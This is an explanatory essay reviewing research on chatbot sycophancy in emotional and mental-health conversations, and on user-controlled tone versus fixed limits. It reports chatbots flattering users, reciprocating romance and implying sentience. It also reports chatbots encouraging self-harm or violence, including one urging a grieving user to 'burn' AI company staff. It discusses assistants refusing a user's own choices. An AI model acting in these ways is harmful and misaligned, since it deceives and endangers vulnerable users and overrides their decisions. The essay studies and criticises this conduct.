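The researchers applied at least one sycophancy label to most of the chatbots' messages, though the paper gives the share as more than 70% in one place and more than 80% in another. In 37.5% of messages, the chatbot attributed great significance to the user or their ideas, such as by telling someone their insight could become "multibillion-dollar IP". But the researchers also counted summaries of what the user had said as sycophancy, and these appeared in 36.3% of messages. Counsellors summarise constantly, and it is the second of Linehan's levels of validation. The overall figure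 therefore exaggerates how much of the behaviour was bad. It also can't be compared with Anthropic's 9%, which is a share of whole conversations judged by a different standard.

The replies to people in crisis are more worrying. When users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm (69 messages), the chatbot acknowledged their feelings in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or suggested other help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. When messages were about violence towards others (82 messages), it acknowledged the users' feelings in 59.6% of cases but discouraged violence in only 16.7%.

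The chatbots encouraged violence in a third of cases, according to the paper's introduction and chart caption. The text elsewhere gives 17%, which appears to be the figure for discouraging violence. One user wanted to kill people at an AI company because he thought they had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and, if he still wanted to "burn them", do it with her beside him. A therapist could have acknowledged his grief without accepting that she had been murdered or endorsing his plan to kill. The chatbots often acknowledged users' feelings without challenging their beliefs or plans.

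After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it in return within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after romantic messages as after others. The affection may have kept people talking, but people already absorbed in a conversation may also have been more likely to become affectionate.

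### How common the harm is, and what caused it

Moore and colleagues can't estimate how many users become deluded, because they recruited people who reported harm and left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. Nobody knows how many similar conversations ended with the user losing interest. They cite Olsen and colleagues' review of psychiatric case notes, which found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. That is further evidence that such cases exist, but the review couldn't include people who never see a psychiatrist, and psychiatrists may not ask about chatbots.

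Anthropic's sample was far larger and didn't depend on complaints, so its 9% figure is a better guide to ordinary use of Claude. But it measures what Claude wrote, not how the replies affected users. Someone may ignore a sycophantic reply or also ask a friend. In 22% of the guidance conversations, people mentioned other sources of support, and some said they were using AI because they couldn't get or afford a professional.

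The cause is just as hard to establish. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he has discovered faster-than-light travel, and it calls him a genius. The log shows that the praise came before he resigned from his job, but not that he had stopped sleeping a week earlier or had believed something similar at twenty, before chatbots existed. The delusion might have developed without the chatbot, or the praise might have turned a passing idea into a conviction. Chandra and colleagues found in a simulation that a sycophantic chatbot could lead even an ideally rational user into a delusional spiral. This makes it plausible that the praise contributed, but a simulation can't establish what happened to a particular man.

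Researchers could obtain some of the missing evidence. Anthropic suggests interviewing people after Claude gives them guidance, to find out what they did with it. Moore and colleagues want companies to give outside researchers anonymised records of harmful conversations and of borderline cases in which nobody reported harm. Researchers could then check whether the chatbot behaved differently when users began to have doubts again.

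## What users should control and what should stay fixed

Developers have to choose limits before anyone knows how common such harm is. The evidence supports giving adults wide control over tone, including bluntness, and letting them ask for arguments against their own views. It also supports keeping facts and warnings the same at every setting. Some of this evidence comes from research on therapists, whose position differs from an assistant's, so some findings apply less strongly to assistants and others more strongly.

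### Chatbots built for therapy

Trials show that typed conversations with therapy chatbots can help people. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to use a chatbot called Therabot or join a waiting list. The Therabot group had improved more at both four and eight weeks. They also rated their alliance with the chatbot about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a therapist.

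The comparison group got no treatment, so the trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the therapy and how much from regular attention. Staff also stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected Therabot 13 times, for example when it gave medical advice. Ordinary assistants don't usually have staff following the conversation.

*Efficacy of a conversational AI agent for psychiatric symptoms* (2026) reports a larger trial of Kai, a chatbot that has a human support team and is, according to EurekAlert!, available at all hours. According to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026), 995 university students spent 12 weeks with Kai, in face-to-face group therapy or on a waiting list. On a 21-point anxiety scale, students with Kai ended up 2.17 points lower than those in group therapy and 2.15 points lower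 than those on the waiting list. Group therapy therefore seems to have done nothing for anxiety, which makes Kai's advantage over it less impressive.

Ordinary assistants may help too. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 147 adults to three weeks with a therapy chatbot, three weeks with ChatGPT, or neither. Depression scores fell more in both chatbot groups than in the group that used neither, and the benefit was similar for the therapy chatbot (d = 0.47) and ChatGPT (d = 0.44). But the study was a small pilot that excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, and a second depression questionnaire showed no significant benefit from either chatbot. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled studies of chatbots that deliver CBT and found a benefit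 for depression (d = 0.40) but none for anxiety (d = 0.03).

The three trials are evidence that people can benefit from talking to a chatbot, but none compared an agreeable chatbot with a challenging one, so they don't show which stance helps.

### What an assistant lacks

A therapist usually begins by finding out what is wrong, but an assistant may know only what the user typed a minute ago, so it can't safely follow advice that depends on a diagnosis. A man with OCD who keeps asking whether he hit a cyclist needs his wife to stop answering, but a driver without OCD who asks once needs an answer. Nor can an assistant safely match its style to a user's reactance, because nobody has measured it. The advice to acknowledge a feeling without vouching for the belief behind it suits an assistant better, because it doesn't require a diagnosis.

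Therapists also agree with clients on a goal, which entitles them to push for change. A DBT therapist can press a patient to change her phone number because the patient has said she wants to stop using drugs. A user who wants help wording a message to her sister hasn't agreed to anything similar. An assistant therefore has little basis for pressing a user to change unless the user has stated a goal. It still has good reason to correct factual errors, since a wrong drug dose is dangerous whatever the user wants from the conversation.

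Like an assistant, an individual therapist often hears only one side of a quarrel, but the therapist may hear it for months and can watch how the client behaves in the room. An assistant has even less evidence for saying that the silent sister feels contempt, so the clinical warning against collusion applies more strongly. It also has less evidence for saying that she doesn't, so a question such as "has she gone quiet like this before?" is safer than either claim.

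Most therapies are meant to end, but an assistant is always available. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. They felt closer to it with each session and found it more useful, whether or not it had personal information about them. By the end, people in two of the three groups were less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances or experts for advice than at the start.

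The exception was a group whose chatbot drew on a questionnaire they had filled in beforehand. The researchers suggest this made the chatbot feel more like a machine and less like a substitute for a person. Every group had a chatbot, so the study can't show that the chatbots caused the drop in the other two groups. Still, the result is a reason not to treat growing closeness and repeat visits as signs of success.

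An assistant also has little chance to repair a strain in its relationship with a user. In the Bern therapies, clients did better when the therapist raised such strains openly. But a user who feels insulted may close the window, leaving the assistant no second session in which to ask what went wrong. An ill-judged confrontation is therefore riskier from an assistant than from a skilled therapist, who could recover from it.

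### People act on the advice anyway

People often say they have followed personal advice from an AI that knows little about them. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied 2,302 British adults. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about three-quarters of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed its advice, as did 62% of those with the most severe problems.

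These are self-reports, and 60% of the hobby group also said they had followed advice, so some people may say yes to such questions easily. The advice also brought no lasting benefit. People who had discussed a problem had slightly lower well-being than the hobby group straight afterwards and about the same at follow-up.

The researchers filtered out harmful replies before anyone saw them, so the trial doesn't show whether people follow bad advice. But if an assistant endorses a plan, many users may carry it out. An assistant may also influence people without agreeing with them. Participants were more likely to follow advice that surprised them, while an overall measure of sycophancy had no detectable link to whether they followed advice. An exploratory analysis did link flattery to following more advice. These are all correlations, and people who wanted to change may have drawn different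 replies from GPT-4o.

### The case for wide user control

The argument for wide control starts from the premise that people differ. About as many people strongly prefer warmth in a therapist as strongly prefer challenge. A single default imposes the taste of whoever trained the model. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker". They cite one early project in which five contractors supplied half of the human feedback, and another in which about 20 workers supplied 80%.

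The main objection is that people who want different things can still benefit from the same thing. There is little evidence that therapy clients improve more when they get the degree of warmth or challenge they asked for. The facts are also the same for everyone, so differences in taste are a good reason to let one user have jokes and another have bullet points, but a poor reason to tell them different things about a drug.

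The second premise is that preferences matter in themselves. Kirk and colleagues argue that control gives users a sense of ownership, so they see the assistant as "my technology". Therapy clients who get the treatment they prefer are also less likely to drop out.

However, a preference may show only what feels good at the time. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a love interest's mixed signals mean anything. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer each time, and the user will probably like it. But over several weeks, such answers may keep the user from seeing that the other person isn't interested. In the choice experiment, too, people picked the agreeing chatbot mainly because they felt understood.

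Better labels would answer part of this objection. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), people who had tried sliders for a chatbot's personality asked for ready-made personalities and for titles such as "Blunt Expert", so they would know what to expect. A title like that describes tone more than stance. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) describes stance more precisely in its instructions for test chatbots. One chatbot had to keep its position under pressure unless the user gave new evidence or a valid reason, and another had to move towards the user's view whenever the user pushed back. With a label such as "will change its answer if you object", users would know what they were choosing.

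The third premise is that adults may decide how others address them. If a man wants an assistant to call his business plan idiotic, it seems overbearing to stop him. The best reply is that his consent covers only himself. If a woman asks for flattery and the assistant condemns her sister to please her, the sister hasn't agreed to that, and she is also harmed if it ends their relationship.

### Antagonistic AI

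*Antagonistic AI* (Cai, Arawjo and Glassman, 2024) takes the third premise furthest. It proposes systems that are deliberately disagreeable, critical or rude, and argues that they could help people build resilience, test their ideas or see themselves more clearly. It distinguishes between playing against the user, disputing the user's ideas, and attacking the user's behaviour, appearance or character.

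Cai and colleagues first tried antagonistic AI systems on themselves. One researcher kept using a system called Debbie Downer, which harshly criticised every idea, regularly at work. In a less successful experiment, the model Llama-2 told a researcher that "quitting smoking is a stupid idea". The team then ran a two-hour workshop in which 17 people, most with a background in computer science, invented antagonistic products. Nobody measured whether such products help, and the researchers don't claim that they do.

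They set three conditions for using antagonism responsibly:

- **Consent:** Users opt in after a full briefing and can stop at any moment. Consent to one kind of attack doesn't extend to others, so someone who wants her ideas torn apart hasn't agreed to insults about her identity.
- **Context:** Harshness that helps someone one day may hurt the next, so the system should ask whether the user is ready for it, even if it also tries to detect their mood.
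- **Framing:** Users know why the system is being harsh and, in a role-play, which character it is playing. Cai and colleagues also suggest a debriefing afterwards.

Meeting these conditions takes much more than choosing a setting from a menu. Consent is the easiest to meet, but it only makes harshness permissible, not useful. Synanon's members volunteered for the Game, but its imitators never showed that the method worked. Context is the hardest condition to meet for an assistant that can't see the user, because someone in a bad state may still say they are ready.

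The evidence also differs between kinds of antagonism. The conspiracy experiments give some support for disputing ideas, whereas attacks on character are closer to the hot seat. An assistant on a combative setting could reasonably dispute users' ideas without attacking their character.

### The case for limits set by developers

Developers can see patterns across many conversations that no single user can. For example, a company can test an assistant on thousands of quarrels to see whether it takes everybody's side. This would justify leaving more decisions to developers if their interests matched those of users. But Cai and colleagues suspect that companies' ethical rules serve partly to shield the companies from criticism, and companies can also make money by keeping people talking. The social psychologist Anat Perry, quoted by Neuroscience News, writes that solutions are "unlikely to arise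 organically from current market incentives". Developers' wider view is therefore a better argument for limits that outsiders can check than for trusting developers' judgement.

Another argument is that people need some friction with one another. Myra Cheng, who led the experiments on quarrels and apologies, told Stanford University that AI makes friction easy to avoid and could weaken people's social skills. Perry defends friction in a 2026 Science commentary, *In defense of social friction*, arguing that sycophantic AI distorts people's social judgements and behaviour. The woman might learn from an awkward phone call that her sister has been ill, which no assistant could tell her.

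But friction isn't always productive. Someone whose partner monitors her spending and reads her messages doesn't need an assistant that urges her to see his side. A developer that trained a model always to favour reconciliation would harm her. A sensible limit would therefore stop the assistant from judging people it knows little about, without requiring it to try to save every relationship.

Cai and colleagues raise the charge of paternalism, objecting to systems that assume "what is good for some is good for all". Anderson and colleagues reply that a developer can offer a mode designed for long-term well-being without forcing it on anyone, as long as the assistant gives reasons when it pushes back and the user can overrule it. They admit that defaults and labels would still steer people.

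The charge is weaker against limits on what an assistant asserts than against limits on what it will help users do, because limits on assertion interfere less with users' choices. If an assistant declines to say that the sister feels contempt, the woman can still cut her sister off and ask for help with the message. But if it refuses to write the message until she has tried calling, it is making a decision that belongs to her.

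Developers also justify limits by the severity of rare harms such as suicide. But when a harm is rare, most alarms are false. Luettgau and colleagues trained a model to tell safe advice from harmful advice, and it was right 96% of the time in tests. When they reviewed GPT-4o's replies by hand, they judged about 0.09% to be potentially harmful. Suppose such a model misclassifies 4% of safe replies and 4% of harmful ones, and one reply in 1,000 is harmful. In 1,000 replies, it would probably catch the harmful one but also flag about 40 safe ones.

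In that trial, a false alarm did little harm because the software just wrote another reply. Detecting users in danger involves a similar calculation, but there a false alarm means treating an ordinary person as a patient. This is a reason to start with a mild response to an alarm, such as a question.

### Who decides what

Kirk and colleagues divide these decisions into three tiers. In the top tier, the company that makes the model must block material that is very likely to be illegal, such as threats of violence. In the middle tier, that company or one building a product on the model can add its own rules, such as requiring the assistant to present several views on contentious subjects. In the bottom tier, users can choose whatever they like within those limits. Kirk and colleagues say it may be acceptable to let a user have a rude or sarcastic model, but that a racist or extremist one would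 risk serious harm to others.

The scheme makes clear who is responsible for each rule, but it doesn't settle the hardest question here, which is whether an assistant should be allowed to tell a woman that her sister despises her. Saying so is legal and isn't extremist, so the framework leaves the decision to companies. Kirk and colleagues also thought companies could give users complete freedom over tone because it carries few risks. The later experiments with warm models give some reason for caution, so a company would have to check that its tone settings don't make answers less accurate.

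No trial has compared assistants with and without the limits discussed next, so the case for them is inferred from research on therapists and chatbots.

### False facts and dangerous beliefs

The strongest candidate for a fixed rule is that an assistant never sincerely tells a user that something false is true. It wouldn't confirm a myth to please someone at the most agreeable setting, or deny that quitting smoking is a good idea to create an argument at the most combative one. Evidence accounted for most of the effect in the conspiracy experiments, so a setting that distorts the evidence would remove the best reason for having an argument. The rule would probably matter most to people who are upset, since models trained to be warm made more mistakes when users sounded sad.

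A model can be wrong, so a rule against endorsing falsehoods will also make it keep repeating its own errors. The model should therefore change its answer when there is good evidence against it, including evidence from the user. The rule can still allow fiction and debating practice, since they aren't sincere claims.

Private facts are harder to handle because the assistant can't check them. Suppose the woman says that a cousin heard her sister call her pathetic. Treating this as false would be insulting. The assistant could say, "If she said that, it's a cruel thing to hear about yourself, and it does make contempt more likely." This lets her report count as evidence without confirming that it's true.

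Delusions and self-harm need a separate rule, because agreeing even once could be disastrous. In the chat logs that Moore and colleagues studied, chatbots often acknowledged users' feelings without discouraging violence. Clinicians advise against both agreeing with a delusion and arguing about it, so the rule also restricts both ends of the agreeableness range. A warm assistant shouldn't confirm that the neighbours are listening through the smoke alarm, and a combative one shouldn't ridicule the idea or argue about it. When a user mentions self-harm, the assistant can acknowledge the despair without approving the plan.

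The harm from gentle scepticism falls mainly on people whose true stories sound delusional. A woman writes that her former husband always knows where she has been and must be tracking her phone. She could be deluded, but stalkers do track phones, and doubting her could leave her in danger. An assistant could ask who has had access to the phone, explain how to review location sharing and suggest a domestic abuse service. Those steps are useful if she is right and do little harm if she isn't. If the checks find nothing and she asks for them again every day, the assistant can discuss the repeated requests with her.

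### Contempt and humiliation

The confrontation trials are the evidence for keeping contempt out of an assistant's replies. Offenders with low self-esteem did worse after harsh treatment, and an assistant can't reliably tell which users are similarly vulnerable. A warm assistant can be contemptuous too, if it comforts the woman by calling her sister a worthless narcissist.

A complete ban on mockery would deprive users of some harmless fun, such as asking for a roast. A narrower rule would allow playful mockery but prohibit it in replies to sincere personal problems, and would require the model to stop as soon as the user objected. Even this rule requires the model to distinguish jokes from confessions, which is difficult when users phrase a confession as a joke, as some do.

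Cai and colleagues mention a real product that tests the rule, a "productivity coach" that watches its user's screen and sends a screenshot to his co-workers if he procrastinates. He agreed to this, the shaming has limits, and it may get him to work. But if he is procrastinating because he is depressed, it will humiliate him most when he is least able to bear it. Someone who builds this for himself accepts that risk for himself, but a company that offered it as an option to millions of people would be taking the risk on behalf of users it knows nothing about.

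### Signs of danger

A user chooses a style that suits his state at the time, so the style should change if he later describes a plan to kill himself, or says he hasn't slept for days because he is close to a great discovery. A combative assistant would stop being combative. A warm one might need to become more direct, since it could soothe him without mentioning the plan. The Therabot and Kai trials both relied on people to handle such moments, so their good safety records don't show that software can handle them alone.

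Anderson and colleagues propose that the assistant respond in steps. It could start by slowing the conversation down, naming the pattern it has noticed and asking whether the user wants a different mode, then move to stronger suggestions and outside help if needed. In an emergency there may be no time for the early steps, but elsewhere they limit the damage from a false alarm. They also reduce the risk that users will stop mentioning death because they get a standard warning whenever they do.

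A man who has had suicidal thoughts for years might choose a blunt style because he is tired of people handling him carefully. Suppose he writes, "Same thoughts as usual tonight." If the assistant switches to a scripted reply and a crisis line number, he may feel that it has stopped listening. If it carries on as normal, it may miss a night when he is in more danger than usual. It could ask, in the blunt style he chose, "Is anything different tonight? Are you thinking of acting on them?" It can't verify his answer, which is a good reason to ask again later and to make human help easy to reach.

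### Younger users

Stricter defaults for minors rest more on caution than on direct evidence, because most experiments on agreeable and challenging chatbots tested adults. Luettgau and colleagues found that younger adults were more likely to follow an AI's advice, but that is weak evidence about 14-year-olds. The argument from consent is also weaker for children, and even Cai and colleagues want restrictions to protect them.

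Stricter settings for teenagers shouldn't make an assistant more soothing. The SPACE trial suggests that anxious children can improve when parents acknowledge their fear and stop accommodating it. A teenage mode that comforted without ever questioning would do only the first of these. A better mode could rule out personal attacks and romantic role-play, keep the same factual standards, and encourage teenagers to involve a trusted adult when something is serious.

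A company can apply such defaults only if it knows users' ages. It can ask users for identification, which reduces their privacy, or guess their ages from what they write, which will put some adults in the wrong group.

The Coming-Out Assistant, one of the workshop's inventions, is a difficult case. It would let young LGBTQ+ people rehearse coming out to their families, with the AI playing relatives who react badly. A 16-year-old might find it easier to face his father after practising, but the model would have to voice a homophobic parent convincingly. Cai and colleagues warn that a public release could also help people produce homophobic abuse in bulk. A cautious version might let the teenager stop at any time and talk the scene over with him afterwards. It might also play a father who is angry and disappointed but uses no slurs, though nobody knows whether that would be realistic enough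 to help.

### Agreeing in advance to be challenged

Users could also ask, while calm, to be challenged when they are upset. On Sunday the woman might tell her assistant, "If I ever ask you to help me cut my sister off, ask me first whether I've phoned her." If she is furious on Thursday night and asks for help with a goodbye message, the assistant would remind her of that request and ask whether she has phoned her sister.

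This would supply the agreed goal that assistants usually lack, and the pressure would come from the user's own instruction instead of the developer's values. Therapists do something similar when they warn new clients to expect confrontation. Anderson and colleagues' proposed "coach" mode also ties its objections to the user's stated goals.

It is hard to decide whether what she wanted on Sunday should count for more than what she wants on Thursday. She may be angrier on Thursday, but she may also know more, for example if her sister has just sent her a vicious letter. Answering one question is little trouble in either case, so the assistant could ask it once and then help. But a commitment she can dismiss so easily may achieve little. A compulsory one-day delay would hold her to it more firmly, but it would be much worse if she needed to get away from her sister that night.

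Researchers could test the mild version by recruiting people who want to be challenged and randomly assigning half of them to receive the reminder. A month later, they could ask both groups what they did and whether they regret it. Asking only how participants felt about the conversation would favour the assistant that gave no reminder.

### One message at three settings

Suppose someone writes: "I've had a cold for four days and my doctor won't give me antibiotics. She obviously doesn't care, so I'm taking the ones left over from last year." The invented replies below show what a tone setting could change.

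| Setting | Reply |
|---|---|
| **Warm** | "Four days of feeling rotten and then a no from your doctor. Of course you're fed up. Colds come from viruses, though, and antibiotics don't work on viruses, so her refusal doesn't mean she doesn't care. Please leave last year's tablets alone. They won't help, and they could give you side effects. Do go back to her if you have trouble breathing, or if you improve and then get worse." |
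| **Neutral** | "Colds come from viruses, and antibiotics don't work on viruses, so the refusal doesn't mean your doctor doesn't care. Don't take the leftover tablets. They won't help and could cause side effects. See her again if you have trouble breathing, or if you improve and then get worse." |
| **Combative** | "No. Colds come from viruses and antibiotics don't work on viruses, so she refused you something useless. That doesn't mean she doesn't care. Leave last year's tablets in the cupboard. They won't help, and they could give you side effects. If you have trouble breathing, or you improve and then get worse, go back and see her." |

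Each reply corrects the same mistake, questions the same inference about the doctor, advises against the same plan and gives the same warning signs. Only the warm reply mentions the patient's frustration. The combative one attacks the reasoning but doesn't call the patient stupid.

Two replies that make the same claims in different tones may still leave different impressions. A patient who gets the warm reply might remember the sympathy and take the tablets anyway, and one who gets the combative reply might take them out of spite. A developer could check for this by showing each version to a different group and asking what they would do next. If the groups' answers differed much, the setting would be changing more than tone, even if comparing the texts had revealed no problem.

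Users could still ask for a different stance. If the patient wanted the best case against the doctor, the assistant could say that the doctor may have rushed the appointment or explained herself badly, but it couldn't claim that antibiotics cure colds.

The three versions should also respond to new information in the same way. If the patient only insists, "I know it's bacterial", none of them has a reason to change its answer. If the patient adds that the fever went away and came back much higher this morning, all three should say it's time to see the doctor again, and none should recommend last year's tablets. If the patient writes that it doesn't matter because nobody would miss them anyway, all three should stop arguing about antibiotics and ask what they mean.
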